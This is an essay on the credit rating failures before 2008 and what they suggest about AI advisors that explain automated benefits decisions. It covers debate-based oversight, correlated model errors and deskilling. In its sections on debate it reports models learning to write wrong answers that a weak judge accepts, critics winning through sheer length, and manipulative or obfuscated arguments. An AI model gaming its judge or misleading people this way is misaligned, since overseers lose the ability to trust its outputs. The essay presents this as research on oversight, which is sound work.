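The evidence for ratings shopping is suggestive. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. This pattern is consistent with issuers going to several agencies and keeping the most generous rating, but some deals may have had only one rating for other reasons.

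There is better evidence that the agencies bent their own standards. Senate investigators found emails showing that staff knew ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to "preserve market share". When the agencies adopted stricter models, they often didn't apply them to securities they had already rated. In a 2007 message quoted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, one analyst said of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

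Emails can be unrepresentative, and the SEC had examined more than two million of them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) was more systematic. For 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, it compared the share of each that one major agency's own model would have graded AAA with the share that received that grade. The model was fairly standard, since its results correlated at 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. But its results correlated at only 0.49 with the final ratings, because the agency adjusted them afterwards.

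Of these adjustments, 84% enlarged the AAA tranche, whereas neutral corrections should have shrunk it about as often as they enlarged it. The average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the AAA share of the deal was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% under the agency's rating. For the best fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

Griffin and Tang tested several factors outside the model that might have justified the analysts' adjustments, including the experience of a CDO's managers and any insurance it carried. None explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. On these deals the model was more accurate than the people who overruled it, although the inquiry commission complained that models had replaced judgement.

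The agency also departed from its published definition of AAA. Until April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its default-rate standard for that rating, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began cutting hundreds and then thousands of ratings. The Senate investigators report that the agencies eventually cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, including all 75 for securities that the lender Long Beach issued in 2006. Of 30 AAA tranches of mortgage-related CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 became junk. Benmelech and Dlugosz list about $520 billion of write-downs by banks, insurers and asset managers. A downgrade is a forecast, so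 the downgrades don't show that investors lost everything on each security, but a rating that fell from AAA to junk within a couple of years was of little use as a guide to long-term risk.

The agencies' defence, which S&P's president gave to Congress in October 2008, was that almost nobody had seen the collapse coming. Griffin and Tang doubt this, citing an estimate by Francis Longstaff and Arvind Rajan that market prices from 2003 to 2005 implied CDO losses of 35% would occur only once in 763 years. It would be a remarkable coincidence for such a rare event to happen so soon. But the people who set those prices had access to the same ratings and recent history, so the estimate may mostly show how widely they shared the agencies' confidence.

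The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs" in the crisis, and four members dissented from the report, according to Rusch in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. How much of the crisis the agencies caused is debatable, since lenders, banks and regulators also failed, but the ratings were clearly much too high. Coval and colleagues attribute the errors more to honest confusion about how fragile the ratings were, and the Senate investigators attribute them more to fees. The adjustments that Griffin and Tang found are hard to explain by confusion alone, because a confused agency would have no reason to be most generous to the deals that scored worst in its own model.

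### What the reforms left in place

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. This addressed the demand for ratings that the rules had created. As Insurance Journal (2011) noted at the time, it did little about who pays for them. *Credit ratings and investments* describes payment by issuers as the business model of the leading agencies. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given investors a way to identify the more reliable ones. Its full report also noted that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models.

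Skreta and Veldkamp warn that having investors pay for ratings could leave the market with too little information. A rating is easy to pass on, so each investor would rather let somebody else buy it. Bolton and colleagues would keep the issuer paying, but would make it pay before it learns the grade, which removes the agency's reason to please it. They would also publish every grade the issuer receives, so that others could see when it had shopped for a better one.

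Publication is harder to arrange in private credit, where funds lend directly to companies. Many ratings of these loans are private, so outsiders can't easily compare them with how the loans later perform.

### Where AI advisors resemble rating agencies

Most people who use an AI advisor have chosen it themselves, and either they or advertisers pay for it, so they aren't so far much like investors reading a grade that the seller bought. The resemblance is much closer when an institution supplies the advisor that explains its own decisions. Suppose a benefits office tries out five chatbots and buys the one whose users file the fewest appeals. Even if all five are honest and their mistakes are random, the office will tend to pick one whose mistakes make refusals sound justified. This is rating shopping, and it would get worse as the office's software became more complex and the chatbots' explanations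 of it diverged. Applied here, Bolton and colleagues' second rule would require the office to publish the results for all five.

Making claimants pay would raise a milder form of Skreta and Veldkamp's problem. An explanation of why the office refused one man's claim is useful mainly to him, so he has some reason to buy it. But uncovering the office's 60-day rule would help thousands of people, and each of them would do better to wait for someone else to pay for the investigation.

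Nobody has to consult an AI advisor the way many funds had to consult ratings. This could change if governments require an explanation for every automated decision. An office would then need an explanation that satisfied the rule and, like the fund manager with his AAA tranche, might not care whether the explanation was any good.

People carry trust from one area to another even when no regulation requires it. They learned to trust AAA ratings through corporate bonds, which the agencies understood fairly well. They learn to trust chatbots by asking about recipes, spelling and computer code, where mistakes are usually easy to notice. A chatbot's good record on spelling is not evidence that it can explain why a benefits office refused a claim.

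By some accounts, three agencies issued about 98% of all credit ratings, and a handful of companies similarly make the leading AI models. More competition among agencies would not necessarily have helped investors, because in both economic models it gives issuers more agencies from which to seek a favorable rating. AI users who choose their own advisors might benefit more from competition, although the gain would be smaller if the AI models made the same mistakes.

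The clearest advantage of AI advisors over credit ratings is that they can answer questions. A rating reduced everything to a few letters, and investors rarely asked what lay behind them. Those who did could learn a lot. In March 2007 an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its model of subprime securities. Fitch answered that it relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. When the analyst asked about other price paths, Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If they fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, with damage that might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Coval and colleagues reproduce the account that First Pacific's chief executive gave that June, before the mass downgrades began.

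First Pacific learned more about the securities by asking Fitch four questions over the telephone than anyone had learned from their ratings. An AI advisor could answer such questions for every investor and recalculate the two-bond table for any correlation the investor wanted to try. In this respect, a good advisor would have remedied the investors' problem. But the call worked because the analyst knew which assumption to question and Fitch answered truthfully. Most buyers of AAA securities could in principle have questioned it too, but they relied on the rating so that they wouldn't have to.

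Mistakes in ratings also come to light, which mistakes in advice may not. The top tranche of GSAMP 2006-S5 kept its AAA rating for a year. Moody's cut it to the lowest investment grade in August 2007 and to junk that December, according to an article quoted by Econlib (2008). That was too late for its buyers, but the grade was public and the missed payments were on record, so anyone could compare them. Griffin and Tang could check hundreds of deals because the agency kept its model's output alongside its final ratings.

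A claimant's conversation with a chatbot is private, and no event like a default exposes the chatbot's errors. If it wrongly tells him that the refusal of his claim was lawful and he doesn't appeal, nobody will ever find out. Thousands of such errors could accumulate without producing anything like July 2007. But researchers can test an AI advisor on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody could test a CDO rating against a housing crash until one happened. A regulator could also repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison on a chatbot, by collecting its answers with and without the supplier's hidden instructions and checking whether the differences consistently favour the office. The supplier would have to hand over both versions and the records showing why the office refused each claim.

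## Competing AI advisors and public understanding

Competition between credit rating agencies probably made their ratings worse, and competition between AI advisors won't necessarily make them honest. If two chatbot companies compete for a customer whose benefits claim was refused, each gains by giving him an explanation he likes, and neither gains by telling him something unwelcome. But if a tribunal hears his case, with one AI advisor working for the benefits office and another for him, each side has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. The strongest arguments that rivalry brings out the truth are about opponents like these, not companies competing for a customer.

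### What opponents have reason to reveal

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who try to sway a decision maker with verifiable facts, which they can withhold but can't forge. Suppose the tribunal has to decide whether the office's refusals are lawful, and the office has a log of each claim's age when the software refused it.

A sophisticated tribunal may not need an advocate for the claimant. It knows that an office with a clean log would produce it, so it treats a withheld log as a bad one. An office with a slightly bad log is then better off showing it than letting the tribunal assume something worse. The same is true of an office with a slightly worse log, and so on, until only an office with the worst possible log has no reason to show it. This works only if the tribunal knows that the log exists and what the office wants.

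An unsophisticated tribunal infers nothing from silence, so the office could mislead it by withholding the log. If the claimant has an advocate with the same log, the two sides will between them disclose everything, because every fact in it favours one side or the other. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision maker, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) find that when two sides choose what to investigate and one side's gain is the other's loss, most preferences lead to full disclosure.

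This reasoning assumes that both sides have the facts, that disclosing them is free, and that the tribunal understands each fact it sees. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that the two sides may reveal nothing when each can reveal facts only about itself. In its example, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work for them. If neither company offers a test that shows whom its drug will help, each sells to 25% of patients. If one company offers a test, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because patients who learn that its drug won't help them buy the other one. If both offer tests, each gets 34%. Both companies would sell more with two tests than with none, but each sells more by withholding its own test whatever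 the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could also test the other's drug, both would do so.

Chatbot companies are in a similar position. Each has little reason to publish its own error rate on benefits questions, but would gladly publish a competitor's. The example also shows that even an advocate working solely for the claimant needs the office's log, because without it the advocate has nothing to reveal.

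Disclosure also costs money, because someone has to find, check and redact the records. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines two parties who hold separate pieces of evidence. A party with mildly helpful evidence expects the other party's evidence, on average, to move the tribunal towards the right view anyway, so it may not think its own is worth the cost of presenting. Adding an advocate can therefore make the office disclose less and leave the tribunal worse informed, even if the two want opposite outcomes. The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs money instead. The paper cites the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If the office faced a similar fine for withholding its log, adding an advocate would always leave the tribunal better informed in this model.

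### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts, but somebody first has to discover the office's 60-day rule. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give a reason to hire two people with opposite goals instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains their reasoning. An employer often can't verify the quality of evidence, so it has to base pay on the resulting decision. But strong evidence on both sides cancels out, which leaves the decision the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

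Suppose that looking for evidence on one side costs a day's work and succeeds with probability *x* = 0.3. A neutral investigator gets a bonus if the evidence changes the decision, and decides at the start how much to search. His chance of a bonus is:

searching one side: x = 0.30

searching both sides: 2x(1 − x) = 0.42

The second search takes as much work as the first but adds only 12 percentage points to the investigator's chance of a bonus, so the bonus has to be worth at least 8.3 days' pay to persuade him to do both. If two advocates instead each get a bonus only when the decision goes their way, each one's search raises their own chance of a bonus from zero to x(1 − x), or 21%, so a bonus of 4.8 days' pay is enough. On average, the employer pays 3.5 days' pay in bonuses to the investigator, or 2 to the two advocates together. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus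 of this kind would persuade the investigator to search both sides.

The argument is weaker for AI. A company can instruct a model to search for evidence on both sides, and the model won't skip the second search to avoid effort. Records from a computer system are also easier to verify than most evidence, so a government could pay for the evidence directly. But the company still pays for the computing, so if it earns a fixed fee, it saves money by ending the search early. A company supplying an advocate would have a reason to keep searching if it earned more when tribunals overturned wrongful refusals.

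### Debates between AI models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this contest for AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI, decides which is right. They meant it mainly as a way to train models. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, models rewarded for winning should learn to be truthful.

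Debate lets a judge settle questions that would be too large to work through alone. If the office's AI claims that all of the office's 100,000 refusals were lawful, the advocate's AI only has to name one that wasn't. The office's AI then has to defend that one, so the judge reads one file instead of 100,000. In theory, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can answer any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time.

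In the 2018 paper's experiment, a simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them to support different answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software checked that the quotes were real. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

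*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested AI judges on more kinds of problems, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see all the relevant material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The early gains therefore seem to have come largely from debaters showing judges facts they didn't have, as Milgrom and Roberts would have predicted. This is encouraging for claimants, who can't see the office's records.

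### How well people judge AI debates

A year later, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that debates also helped people judge controversial claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

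Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and that statement was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages imply that it had only 92 members, so its final score isn't clearly better than guessing. Adding people who judged a debate alone before discussing it with others gives better evidence. In this larger group, 61.3% chose the right statement, as did 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

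The single AI was also a weak comparison for debate, because the researchers made it defend a false statement half the time. Someone who believed an advisor that was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, far more often than the people who read debates. Debate is most useful when people have no good reason to trust the advisor, such as when the advisor belongs to the office whose decision it is explaining.

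A correct verdict also doesn't show that the judge understands the subject. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking a separate group about a related question that their debate hadn't covered. 58.4% of them answered correctly, compared with 50.6% who had answered the debated question correctly beforehand. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

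In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style could sway people. They had AI models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

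Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the manipulative style. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The study included only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. No group heard only one side, so the study can't show whether people would do better without an opponent, only that an opponent doesn't fully protect them from manipulation.

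Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be a real advantage, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve. Overall accuracy averaged only about 52%, barely better than guessing.

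Of the people who explained their choice by citing physical evidence, 77% named the culprit, compared with 46% of the others. Those who cited evidence may just have been more careful readers. But a tribunal could reasonably require each AI to point to a record that a person can look at, such as a dated medical report.

### Arguments too long to check

Judges often can't check everything debaters tell them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a coding or logic problem and another criticise the solution for a weaker AI judge. In three of five combinations of models, the critic helped, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic's input, treating the criticism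 as testimony rather than as a claim to verify.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but people could easily do the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI they think knows more than they do. In Hardwig's terms, a tribunal member who takes the advocate's word has only changed whom she depends on. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument after the first criticism. If this holds for people, a claimant could get most of the benefit from one explanation and one reply, which together are short enough that he might read them.

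In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high as training continued. A model that the researchers rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%.

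But in early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limits also kept the critic from making some points with enough nuance. The 60-day rule would fit in 150 words, but a fair account of software that weighs hundreds of factors might not.

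A dishonest debater could also hide a mistake in an argument with hundreds of steps. Its opponent might know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge would have no single point to examine. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated arguments. A 2025 variant called prover-estimator debate reduces the problem in theory under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that a tribunal could use it.

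### An advocate against the office's AI

A government could set up such a contest for benefits decisions. When the benefits office refused a claim, its AI would give a short explanation and cite the records behind it. An advocate's AI would then challenge the explanation, and a person would decide. Beniers and colleagues give a reason for having the parties investigate in turn. The government can base the second party's pay on what the first has found, which makes the search cheaper but slower.

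The office would have reason to pick a weak advocate, and most claimants couldn't afford one. A legal aid fund or a levy on companies that sell software to the government could pay instead. Paying the advocate for each overturned refusal would encourage it to search hard for errors, but also to contest lawful refusals, so the tribunal would need a way to reject weak cases quickly.

The advocate would need the same records as the office's AI, and preferably a copy of the software to test with altered claims. Other claimants' medical records are private, so the advocate might have to work inside a secure system and publish only totals. The tribunal would also need a way to confirm that a cited record is genuine, as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had for quotations.

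The outcome depends a great deal on who judges the arguments. A court can order the office to produce its log, and a specialist tribunal sees enough cases to notice a pattern. A journalist can't compel anyone to disclose anything, but has time to check documents and can tell thousands of claimants about the 60-day rule. A claimant reading two short arguments at home has the least to work with, but may still learn enough to see that the office's reason doesn't fit his file.

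Several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts and gave confident people more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debates, up from 45.8% before. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing, so a tribunal could ask its members to vote before they talk.

An AI judge would be faster and cheaper, but the effect of debate on accuracy depended on the model. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. With an AI judge, no person in the process would have examined the evidence. People would still have to judge some cases. A public archive of the arguments and outcomes would let researchers check whether the office's AI gave everyone the same false reason.

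### Advisors that share their mistakes

An AI advocate can expose its opponent's error only if it can recognise it. If both AIs make the same mistake, the judge hears both sides agree on something false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong would have picked the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, but every pair among 349 models did so more often. On another set, two related Llama models picked the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

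More accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes. This may partly be because the questions they still get wrong have a plausible wrong answer, so it doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Whatever the cause, a claimant who gets a second opinion from another leading model may be most reassured when both models have made the same plausible mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Someone who followed the majority vote of 15 models would have been right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for someone who asked only the best model.

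The study also gives some reason for hope about debate. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so another model had the right answer for roughly five in six of the best model's mistakes. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. But a correct minority view, which would lose a vote, could still win a debate if the judge can recognise a good argument for it.

Whether the right answer wins when AI advisors confer may depend on how different the models are. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges false beliefs about the topic of a debate, then had the judges discuss the debate in panels of three. When all three were copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned right answers 18.7% of the time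 and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the difference in models may not explain the whole change.

AI advisors can share mistakes because developers train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, and may use one model's answers to train another. Unrelated models can also rely on the same bad evidence, such as a log with false reasons in it. If one company supplies both advisors, a rule against criticising its products could keep both from pointing out the products' faults.

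Instructing a model to attack an explanation solves only part of this problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the same model argued both sides because the researchers told it to. Such an instruction makes the advocate look for flaws, but doesn't help it find those the model usually misses. A government should therefore prefer an advocate from a different company, and test it on old cases that the office's AI is known to have explained wrongly. The test matters because even another company's model adds little if it accepts the same false explanations.

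### Unequal resources and rivals who want to please

The office's supplier could probably afford far more computing than a legal aid fund. That advantage matters less when the dispute is about a simple fact. Once the advocate has a graph showing that refusals jump at day 60, no amount of computing will remove the jump. But the office's AI could offer 40 other explanations for it, such as seasonal illness or a shortage of doctors, and the advocate would have to answer each one. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model excludes this by assuming that nobody can drown out an opponent with useless messages. A tribunal would have to enforce a similar condition by limiting the length of arguments, and perhaps by making the office pay for equal computing on both sides.

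An office defending a refusal before a tribunal might only need to make the matter look unsettled. To delay regulation for years, tobacco companies only needed the public to think that experts disagreed about whether smoking was safe. If the tribunal upholds refusals whenever it is unsure, the office's AI can win by confusing people. Requiring the office to show that its decision was lawful would remove that advantage.

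If developers train opposing AIs to win a judge's approval, both may learn whatever style wins, as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to write at length. The judge would then see two polished arguments that neither AI had a reason to make easier to check, and might become more sceptical without becoming more accurate, as Palod and colleagues' participants did.

Outside a tribunal, people can avoid the opposing side. A claimant who pays for his own AI advocate will probably like one that tells him he has a strong case, and the minister may prefer one that tells her the office is doing well. Each could find a company willing to supply it. AI advisors would then compete widely, but neither the claimant nor the minister would hear the argument against their own view unless somebody made them listen.

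## Expertise needed to judge explanations, and its loss through reliance

When the benefits office's AI and a claimant's AI advocate disagree, a tribunal member who knows little about the software still has to decide which to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can have good grounds for trusting one human expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

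### Choosing between two experts

Much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice can compare how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. When the experts are AI systems, smooth replies are no evidence of expertise, and even unanswered objections become a poor guide, because a language model almost never runs out of replies.

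Agreement from other experts seems more promising, but Goldman points out that a guru with a thousand slavish followers is no more credible than the guru alone. Suppose a refusal is as likely to be lawful as not, and an advisor that is right 80% of the time says it is lawful. The odds that it is lawful become 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. If a second advisor agrees, the novice should multiply those odds by:

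P(second agrees | first is right) ÷ P(second agrees | first is wrong)

The second advisor in each row of this table is right about 80% of the time:

| Second advisor | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the refusal is lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Similar model | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Copy | 100% | 100% | 80% |

AI models often share mistakes, so asking another chatbot is probably worth much less than the top row suggests. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to have exceptions. If a welfare lawyer always follows one advisor because she tested it against four others, her agreement with it adds no new facts about the case but is still evidence that the advisor is good.

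Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people whose methods and knowledge satisfy them. A law degree is informative partly because people who can pass law exams can usually do related work. That inference is riskier for an AI, which may pass the same exam and then make a mistake that few lawyers would. An AI's certification can also go out of date quickly, because the supplier can replace the model a week later.

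An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofits funded them, compared with 5% when drug companies did. A claimant can similarly ask who pays for the office's chatbot, but the answer helps only if another advisor has less of a stake in the claim. Goldman warns that novices have great trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares. This may apply to AI advisors, because a few companies with similar business models make most of the leading ones.

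Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, only an expert could know whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the expert was right. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. Track records are even more useful for AI, because researchers can test models on the same thousand old cases, while no lawyer would agree to such a long test.

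Some of an advisor's statements can never be checked this way. If it predicts that the office will refuse a disability claim next week, the claimant will soon know whether it was right, but if it explains why the office refused him, he may never find out whether the explanation is correct. Accurate predictions are only partial evidence that the explanations are correct, since knowing disability law is enough to predict most decisions.

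*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem, and Goldman himself called his results "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". But he also suggests that once novices have verified a few experts by their track records, those experts can train others and vouch for them. Most people therefore don't need to be able to tell a good explanation of an AI-run system from a bad one, as long as some people can and the public has reason to trust them. The claim that AI advisors can remedy disempowerment can survive on that weaker premise, but only if such people continue to exist.

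### How reliance could weaken the check on itself

The worry that there won't be is an argument with three premises:

1. Judging an explanation of a system takes skill in the system's subject.
2. People gain and keep that skill through practice.
3. People who rely on AI advisors get less practice.

If all three are true, relying on AI advisors makes people worse at judging them. The loss would be hard to notice, because people who get worse at finding errors will find fewer of them and may conclude that the advisor has improved.

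The classic source for this argument is *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, so the output swings around its target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. The operator will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

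Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching is not enough to prevent this loss of expertise, because people don't understand or remember much of what they never use. She also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run the plants by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Today's welfare lawyers are like those supervisors, because they learned to read a claimant's file before an AI could do it for them.

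Supervising a machine is also a poor way to practise a skill. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge those decisions is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

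Bainbridge wrote about people who control machinery, so her paper can't establish how quickly people who read AI explanations lose the ability to judge them. Newer studies have measured AI's effect on skill directly, but none has tested the skill of judging explanations of an AI-run system.

### Whether experts lose a skill they already have

The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI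 arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. Over-reliance on the AI could explain that result, but so could busier clinics or healthier patients. With the AI off, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

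Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After they stopped using it, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was not significantly different from their starting rate, so the AI seems to have had no lasting effect on their skill.

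Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. However, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), an observational study of 4,712 patients at one centre, half of the examination rooms had AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors may improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and the study's margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

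On balance, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse within a few months is weak. It provides little information about what would happen over ten years, or to a skill that people stop using altogether.

### Whether beginners fail to learn

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code, but they did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026).

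The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether those who had used the AI would have caught up after a week of using Trio. In another randomised experiment that measured learning, Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish school students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam without AI.

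In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments in which people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Most participants could already do the tasks, so the experiments fall somewhere between studies of failure to learn and studies of skill loss.

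| Task | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI help before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, because weak students could get their answers from GPT-5. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before they had access to the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

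People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the effect probably arose partly because participants had missed some practice and partly because they had got used to quick answers. They also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A claimant with a year's income at stake would presumably try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months.

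### Ways of keeping the skill

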